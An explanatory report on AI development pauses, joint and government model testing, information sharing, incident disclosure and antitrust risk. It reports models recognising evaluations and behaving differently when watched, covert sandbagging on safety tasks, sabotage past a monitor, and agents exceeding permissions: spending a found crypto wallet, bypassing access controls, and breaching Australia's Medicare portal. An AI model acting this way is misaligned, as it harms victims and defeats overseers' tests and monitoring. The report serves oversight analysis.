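Suppose a company needs 90 days of research to build each new model, and the research depends completely on having the newest one. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 104 days. The company now does in 104 days what it used to do in 90, so it works at 90/104, or 87%, of its old speed and has slowed by about 13%. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, makes the cycle 165 days and slows research by about 45%. For a cycle of *c* days and a wait of *w* days, the slowdown is

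$$S = \frac{w}{c+w}$$

The real effect is smaller because research doesn't stop during the wait. People keep working, and so do older models. If research continues at a fraction *f* of its normal speed, each day of waiting loses only 1 − *f* days of progress, and the formula becomes

$$S = \frac{w(1-f)}{c+w(1-f)}$$

METR's study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of *f*. Tech Trenches reports that METR thinks around 80% of the doubling in the company's speed probably came from its own use of AI. If its speed rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, so without AI Anthropic would work at 1.2, or 60% of its present speed. During a waiting period it would lose only the newest model's help, so the true figure should be higher than 60%.

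| Speed of research during the wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 75-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of normal | 13% slower | 40% slower | 45% slower | 50% slower |
| 60% of normal | 6% slower | 21% slower | 25% slower | 29% slower |
| 90% of normal | 2% slower | 6% slower | 8% slower | 9% slower |

These figures give a rough estimate that Anthropic's present rule slows its research by at most about 6%, and perhaps by much less. With a threefold speed-up, the top of METR's range, the same method gives a slowdown of about 8%. The slowdown would be smaller if Anthropic already spent part of the 14 days testing a new model before using it for research.

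A fixed wait would slow progress more if AI made research much faster, because it would take up a larger share of each research cycle. With a 30-day cycle, and research that depends completely on the newest model, a 14-day wait slows progress by 32% instead of 13%. Amodei's comparison with a control rod is therefore reasonable.

However, access to older models limits how much a waiting period can slow research. If research without the newest model runs at 60% of normal speed, the slowdown cannot exceed 40% however long the wait lasts, because the company could build the next model without it. Only a wait long enough to leave researchers with models several generations old would do more. According to annawang, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has suggested a rule of this kind that would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to do or assist AI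 research.

### Objections to short delays

Many critics think the delays are too short to matter. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, far longer than six weeks. Investors don't seem to have considered the new delay costly either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Investors may already have known about the delay, since the company had disclosed one of more than a month in its October filing for the stock market listing.

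Amodei replies that six weeks is substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a fair measure of how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, but it is little help in judging whether six weeks is enough to make the next model safe. That depends on the work, since six weeks is plenty of time to fix known security holes but very little time to learn how to tell whether a model is deceiving its developers. Similarly, the 14-day wait gives testers time to find problems that show up quickly but not those that emerge over weeks of use.

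Rivals have also carried on during each delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. In June, Scientific American quoted a sceptic of Anthropic's earlier pause proposal who thought Elon Musk would never slow down.

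This is a good argument for a common rule, and many people inside the companies agree. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. The argument is weaker against short delays by one company, since OpenAI and Anthropic both remain competitive.

A common American rule would still not cover China. The investor David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, argues that regulation would make models queue for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage, because China would not accept the same constraints (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A fixed wait avoids most of the queue, since it ends on a known date unless an agency extends it. It also restricts only research on future models, so a company could sell the new model during the wait.

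Losing ground to China is a stronger objection. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. If a 75-day wait slowed American research by 25% and Chinese developers did not slow down, American companies would lose about three months of their lead each year, and a six-month lead would be gone in two years. A 14-day wait would lose them about three weeks a year. American companies could therefore accept the shorter wait for a long time, but the longer one for only a year or two, unless China also slowed down or the United States held it back in other ways, such as by restricting chip exports.

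Another objection is that older models continue the research during the wait, so it doesn't interrupt recursive self-improvement at all. This is true, but slowing research is only part of the purpose. The wait also gives people time to study a new model before it influences its successor. If the new model turns out to sabotage research or hide its mistakes, it is much better to have used its predecessor for those weeks, because people have had longer to find the predecessor's flaws.

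Some people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, think only a ban would be enough. If nobody knows how to control a model far more capable than people, testing it for 90 days will not help, and the developer may use it anyway afterward. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

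Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. He argues that the worry about authoritarian states counts against a pause by one company or country but not against a universal one, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support that. He also finds that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't. This gap is serious because a promise to stop means little if nobody knows what evidence would trigger it.

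A permanent ban would need far more agreement than a short wait. If a 14-day rule covers a harmless model by mistake, researchers lose two weeks with it, but a ban would keep that model from the public forever. Supporters of a ban would therefore have to settle which models are too dangerous to build, a question that a short wait lets people leave open.

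## How does joint testing of models work?

A pause or waiting period gives people time to study a model, and that time is more useful if they trust the same tests. In a joint evaluation, two or more parties test a model and share methods, access or results. They don't need to agree beforehand on how high a score is dangerous. Suppose a developer would add safeguards once a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and an official would want them at 20%. If both accept the tasks, they will agree that a model that completes 10% doesn't need the safeguards yet and that one that completes 80% does. If the result is between 20% and 60%, they will still disagree, but only about where the threshold should be.

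### From choosing tasks to publishing results

The parties begin by choosing tasks. Each usually brings tests it has already built, which saves work and exposes the model to situations its developer hadn't thought of. They also have to decide what counts as a pass. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight governments and the European Commission tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). A refusal counted as a pass when the user asked for help with fraud, and as a failure when the request was harmless. Without the second rule, a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

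Next, the developer decides how much access to give:

| Access | What testers can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Test roughly what customers get | Filters and refusals can hide what the model is able to do |
| Interface with outside filters relaxed | See how the model itself handles dangerous requests | The model's own training to refuse still hides some abilities |
| Version without safety training | Measure abilities that refusals would hide | Outsiders get to use a much more dangerous model |
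| Weights | Run the model themselves, retrain it and examine its internal activity | The testers' computers become a second place from which someone could steal the weights |

Sealed processors might one day let outsiders test a model without being able to copy its weights.

The parties then agree on how much effort to put into elicitation. Time is often the scarcest resource. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An agreement should therefore set a minimum number of days, and the evaluation report should state how many the testers had.

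The tester and the developer each worry about the other keeping data from the test. The tester's questions pass through the developer's computers, and a developer that kept the questions could train its next model to do well on the test. The tester receives the model's answers and could use them to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Deleting the questions and answers prevents both, but then nobody can recheck a disputed score. A neutral third party could hold the records instead.

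The developer should see the results before publication and be able to point out mistakes, but not to block publication. A joint test could copy terms from Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI for its work inside the company. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

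### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. Both used the public interface, and each relaxed some external filters for the other. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. A version of Claude played a user and invented long, unusual situations, and Claude also scored the conversations. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

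No model from either company was "egregiously misaligned". On most tests, o3 did as well as the Claude models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, sometimes to the point of encouraging apparent delusions.

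OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

Neither company claimed that the comparison was fair. Anthropic required OpenAI's models to use tools through a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. Another of Anthropic's tests measured whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded much more often, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. A reader who saw only the scores could conclude that Claude was far better at sabotage.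 OpenAI's testing had a similar problem, because it reused attacks developed against OpenAI's own models, which may miss some of Claude's weaknesses.

The exercise is therefore good evidence that certain problems exist, but it is not a reliable way to compare the safety of different companies' models. It also covered behaviour more than dangerous capabilities, so it could not have shown whether a model had crossed a biological capability threshold.

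Anthropic expected such close cooperation to remain a small part of its testing because it takes a lot of organising, and thought that publishing test materials would reach more developers. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run but wanted more standardised software for the next round. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked the special access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use.

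### The agreement the two companies did not finish

In September 2026, news broke that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a more formal arrangement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that they would sign a legally binding contract, access each other's commercial models through the usual developer interface, and not retain the data.

Accounts conflict on the status of the deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models. Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes ongoing negotiations. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the deal reached the contract stage and that the companies then abandoned it for unknown reasons. The original story, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test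 Each Other’s AI*, supports Ehsan's version, since its headline is in the past tense and the story dates the idea to before the summer's security incidents. The agreement is best treated as lapsed unless one of the companies announces otherwise.

Even if it had been signed, the agreement would have covered only models already on sale. Testing under it could not have informed a decision to release a model, or caught a problem like the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased one. Elon Musk went further that month, proposing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release.

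Ehsan doubts that any voluntary form of joint testing can last. A competitor that searches a company's model for weaknesses learns what they are, and could also use the model's answers for distillation. If the competitor warns in writing that the model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning against the company in court. Musk made the same point about legal risk, and thought the liability would be "enormous".

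That liability makes cross-testing more useful because it gives a company a strong reason to fix what its rival finds. But it also gives a company a reason not to invite testing. A law that required every developer to take part would remove the advantage of opting out, though it could also favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford the tests.

### Pre-release testing by governments

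A government institute avoids some of these problems because it sells no competing model and can test several companies' models in the same way. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in fields including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

The United States followed in August 2024, when its own AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before and after release. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted that the agreements' full text was not public. The announcement didn't define which findings would require action, or what would happen if a company ignored them. These omissions probably made the agreements easier to sign, since a company could accept the tests without accepting anyone else's threshold. They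 also left the company free to release the model regardless of the test results.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still tests models. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented an executive order that gave security officials a larger role. Unpublished results can still help the government and the developer, but they don't help settle a dispute with anyone else, including other governments.

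Cooperation with Britain then became harder. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time AISI had been excluded from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, though AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The official explanation, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

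On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the leading models before release after all. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). AISI has had this access so far. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that it tested a pre-release version of November's Claude Mythos 5.2 with the model's safeguards switched off.

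Britain also signed agreements with Australia in May and with Germany in June. Neither country has a developer comparable to the leading American ones, so the agreements help the countries share methods and findings but can't replace access to American models.

Access can also come with conditions that distort a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process its models' full written reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. In one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of an earlier OpenAI model's misconduct and missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the reasoning. AISI suspects that models from one family share blind spots, and said the condition made its tests less effective and harder to compare with others.

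### How small differences in settings change the results

Governments that want to rely on one another's tests need to know whether they would get the same score from the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, checked this in the autumn of 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which all three could access because anyone can download its weights. They used the same public tests, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, including questions that the text doesn't answer).

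Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results:

| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after joint checking | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed by 6.5 points at first. The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to two settings, which controlled how a program extracted the final answer from the text and how long the model's answer could be. After the teams fixed these settings, Singapore's apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of those errors had come from the test.

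The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the American team let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. None of the teams had made a mistake. The American score was a better estimate of what the model could do when testers worked to improve its performance, while the British score was closer to what it did with very little effort from testers. If the three governments had agreed on a threshold of 80, the model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones.

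The American and British reading scores were 9.4 points apart, although their stated margins of error were only 0.3 and 0.4 points. Such margins cover only chance variation within one team's set-up, so they did not help in spotting differences between the teams. To show the other sources of variation, the institutes suggested reporting a range of scores over different levels of effort and registering the method before the test.

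A second exercise, in February 2025, covered testing in different languages. The third, which Seah and colleagues describe, turned to agents and three further sources of disagreement: language, the choice of tasks, and who does the marking. Participants gave two models 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Two other models marked the results, and people who knew each language checked them. The organisers calculated how often the people and the marking models disagreed. Britain led separate tests on cyberattacks.

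The organisers cared more about method than about the models' scores. They wrote simulated tools for the agents, which avoided real harm but made the tests less realistic. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a later exercise in which participants tried to fix this, partly because people and automated graders had disagreed about ordinary tasks in which the right handling of private data depends on context. The United States, which has the most important developers, helped lead the first exercise, but Seah and colleagues do not list it among the participants working out common methods in the third.

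### A proposed standards body

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which an American-led body would test frontier models. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises brokers in the United States. Sam Altman also supported the idea. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a September CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. Later in the autumn, the leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, which, according to Mowshowitz, gave them permission to meet and agree on safety standards. Competition law had been one reason for caution about such meetings.

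A body of this kind could make the network's exercises routine, fixing the settings, keeping the tasks secret and testing every company's models in the same way. It would still need some power over the companies. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business because American law requires firms that deal with the public to join it. A body that companies could leave freely would lack that power. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside tests also need measurement standards, a way to report failures and a duty to fix them, or they risk becoming "a checkbox exercise".

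Companies may resist giving it that power. In September, OpenAI called for international technical standards, including shared benchmarks for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, but argued that these standards should not automatically become licensing requirements. Each government would then choose its own threshold, which would make the standards easier to agree on but less likely to stop a dangerous release.

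### Models that recognise a test

All these arrangements depend on a model behaving in a test roughly as it does in use, which is becoming harder to assume. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

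Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its own audits and linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company does not report whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, which is information needed to correct the score.

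Models may behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 23% of the real cases.

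The model's success depended on its guess about the purpose of the test. When it guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the genuine warnings for tricks. Hsu and Arnesen checked the effect of purpose with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

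The study covers one test and matched test runs to real cases only approximately. Even so, it shows that a gap between test scores and behavior in real use can make a pass mark misleading. With a gap of 20 points, a model that respects warnings 80% of the time in use would score 60% and fail a test with a pass mark of 70%. On another test, scores could be higher than performance in use, and a dangerous model could pass. Only the developer has the records of real use needed to correct for the gap, so outside testers can't do so unless the developer shares them or makes the comparison itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in use, so a joint test may be more reliable for ranking models than for deciding whether one is safe enough.

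Models can also underperform on tests of ability. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI experiment in which Astra met about 10% of the marking criteria on programming tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matching tasks presented as capabilities work. OpenAI has no evidence that the model did this strategically. But outside testers who honestly describe their work as safety research might underestimate a model's ability by more than a third. Anthropic's risk report also raises the possibility that people could instruct a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. This is harder to do in a joint test if the developer has not seen the tasks.

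More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI warns that an environment that looks real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Realism can also be dangerous. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI and Anthropic each analysed the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats, the model often decided its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real. This is sensible because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage.

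### One result, two readings

Parties who trust a score can still disagree about what it means. OpenAI, for example, took the 70% refusal rate in its test of Claude as a sign that the models recognised their own uncertainty, but also as a limit on their usefulness. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions, answers 20 correctly and gets 10 wrong, while another declines 10, answers 50 correctly and gets 40 wrong. Someone worried about false medical advice would prefer the first model because it gives fewer wrong answers, and a company selling a research assistant might prefer the second because it gives more right ones.

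It helps here too if each party records beforehand which result would make it act, even if the parties choose different thresholds. In the hacking example, if the model completed 40% of the tasks, the developer could not claim afterwards that it had always considered 40% too low to worry about. Nor could the official lower the threshold to 10% for the next model without explaining why. The official would still need some power to make the developer act.

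## What information do developers and governments exchange, and what holds it back?

Developers and governments exchange five kinds of information: test results, reports of incidents, vulnerabilities in models, methods for building safeguards, and measures of how fast AI is progressing. People who disagree about thresholds can still use most of this information. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, other hospitals need to know how it got in, whatever they think about the model's overall abilities.

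| Kind of information | Who tells whom | How fast | Protection | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A developer tells the victim, a government or the public | In 2026, often months after the event | None once it is public | Repair the damage and look for the same behaviour elsewhere |
| Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks | Developers tell each other | Ideally before attackers find them | A confidential channel with limits on use | Fix the same weakness in its own model |
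| Test results | A developer and a government institute tell each other, or developers do | Around the time of a release | A contract or voluntary agreement | Test other models for the same ability and prepare defences |
| Safeguard methods | Developers tell each other, or publish | Rarely urgent | The company leaves out trade secrets | Copy or improve the method |
| Measures of progress | A developer tells the public | At intervals the developer chooses | The company decides what to include | Follow the trend and argue for a faster or slower pace |

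### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel for rival developers to share information. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, which the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* described as a form of responsible disclosure. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage.

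The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what the agreement covers. Members may share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with those models, and "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives this information may use it only for nine safety and security purposes, including testing its own models, improving its safeguards and planning its response to incidents. If OpenAI passes on a jailbreak, for example, Google may train Gemini to resist it but may not use it to build a better commercial product.

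That limit is easier to apply to a jailbreak than to a capability. If a company hears that a rival's model can find a new class of software flaw, it learns that this ability is achievable, and its researchers can't forget that when they plan their next model.

By February 2026, Frontier Model Forum members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance and build test sets for requests that could have harmless or harmful purposes. It credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no count of items shared, no typical delay and no example of a fix. The agreement does not require members to share, so they can withhold embarrassing weaknesses.

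Neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer was among the six companies, even though a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies first and is exploring exchanges with governments. In June testimony, the Forum's executive director described the private channel as an addition to what the Forum publishes on its website (Meserole, 2026).

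### Anthropic's three measures

The Forum's agreement does not cover how fast its members' research is moving. Anthropic published some of this information on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the main figures:

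| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research led by AI | Share of AI research and development in which Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February |
| Coverage of monitoring | Share of AI agents' actions that pass through an automated monitor before they take effect | 100% in August 2026 |
| Computing for safety | Share of the computing power for AI research and development that goes to safety work | About 6% in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, or about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research |

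The first measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The 26% is the share of work rated AL4. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic's models made the ratings using Slack messages and other internal records.

This share does not measure how much faster research has become. If all tasks were equally long, and Claude finished its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which implies AI also helps a great deal with work that people still lead.

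The monitoring figures cover about 30,000 agents working at any one time. In August, the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these go on to a human reviewer. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, so people review roughly one in every one to two million transcripts.

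Full coverage means the monitor examines every action, but it doesn't show how much misconduct the monitor detects. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of their misconduct. Anthropic could distinguish between the two by planting a thousand known violations among the agents' actions and publishing how many the monitor blocked.

Anthropic calls its computing figures conservative and accepts that they are an imperfect guide, because some safety research depends more on people than on processors. It still thinks computing power is useful to report because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An outsider could check how many processors a job used, but would still have to decide whether the job was safety work. Because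 safety and capabilities research overlap, a company under pressure to raise its 6% figure might relabel some jobs as safety work.

Anthropic wants other developers to publish the same measures, and plans to have outside evaluators inside the company monitor its own measures. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic believes any frontier developer could reproduce the first measure from its own records. There is no standard method yet, and OpenAI chose perplexity instead when it published its own figures in November. For now, the measures are more useful for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies.

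### OpenAI's 19 published cases

Delays matter most for incidents, because the victim may remain exposed until someone reports the incident. According to *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it weeks later.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing cases in which its models took unauthorised actions, and acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company prioritises new kinds of misbehaviour, significant changes in known kinds, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

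By 16 October the list had 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June, and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it to complete a test. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then treated the funds as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September. In another, which OpenAI marked as critical, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

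Other developers can use the cases to search their own records for similar behaviour. The cases don't show how often OpenAI's models misbehave, because the company selected them as instructive examples from a review of billions of runs. A developer that reports fewer cases may have safer models or may have searched less thoroughly. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who calls the process a step in the right direction but notes that it remains "internal and voluntary".

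Reporting has probably become faster. One of the 19 cases dates from 6 October, so OpenAI published it within ten days. But a company that controls its own list can publish an easy case quickly and take much longer to publish one that might lead to a lawsuit.

Fixed reporting rules would bring back part of the dispute about thresholds, because somebody has to define an incident. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a broad definition would bury serious cases under trivial ones, while a vague one would lead companies to report different things. The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, and worries that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. This concern is reasonable, but a mistake in defining an incident usually does little harm. For example, if a company reports a harmless event, an official wastes an hour reading about it.

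### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows where delays arise when developers and governments exchange information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages released in parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

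| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From the internal record to OpenAI's first notice | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the notice to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first stage was a failure to detect the breach. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, so it should detect a similar breach much sooner.

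OpenAI already knew during the second stage, so better monitoring would not have shortened it. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Frontier Model Forum had argued in May that deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, since early reports can be unreliable. However, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't need a complete explanation to start checking its server. A short warning within a day or two, followed by a full report weeks later, would have let the agency start checking while OpenAI investigated. European cybersecurity law already splits some reports in this way.

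The government caused the third delay. OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox for security reports from the public, and nobody at Services Australia looked at it for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff then took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which might have understood the message at once, did not hear of it for nine days. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice, and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the breach. Governments and developers could prevent much of this delay if each government named one office to receive such reports at any hour and each developer kept a list of those offices.

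### What competition law forbids

A developer that warns a victim takes little legal risk under competition law. Rivals who discuss how fast to develop AI take much more.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, but they judge exchanges of information case by case. Exchanges about current or future prices, costs and production plans are the riskiest, especially in an industry with few companies, because rivals who know each other's plans can hold back products without a formal agreement. For AI companies, such sensitive information probably includes release dates, prices and the timing of training runs. Sharing a jailbreak reveals much less about a company's commercial plans.

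On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development, mainly on 12 September, when the other three companies' leaders publicly welcomed Amodei's essay. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

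The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, so they would presumably accept Anthropic's six-week delay.

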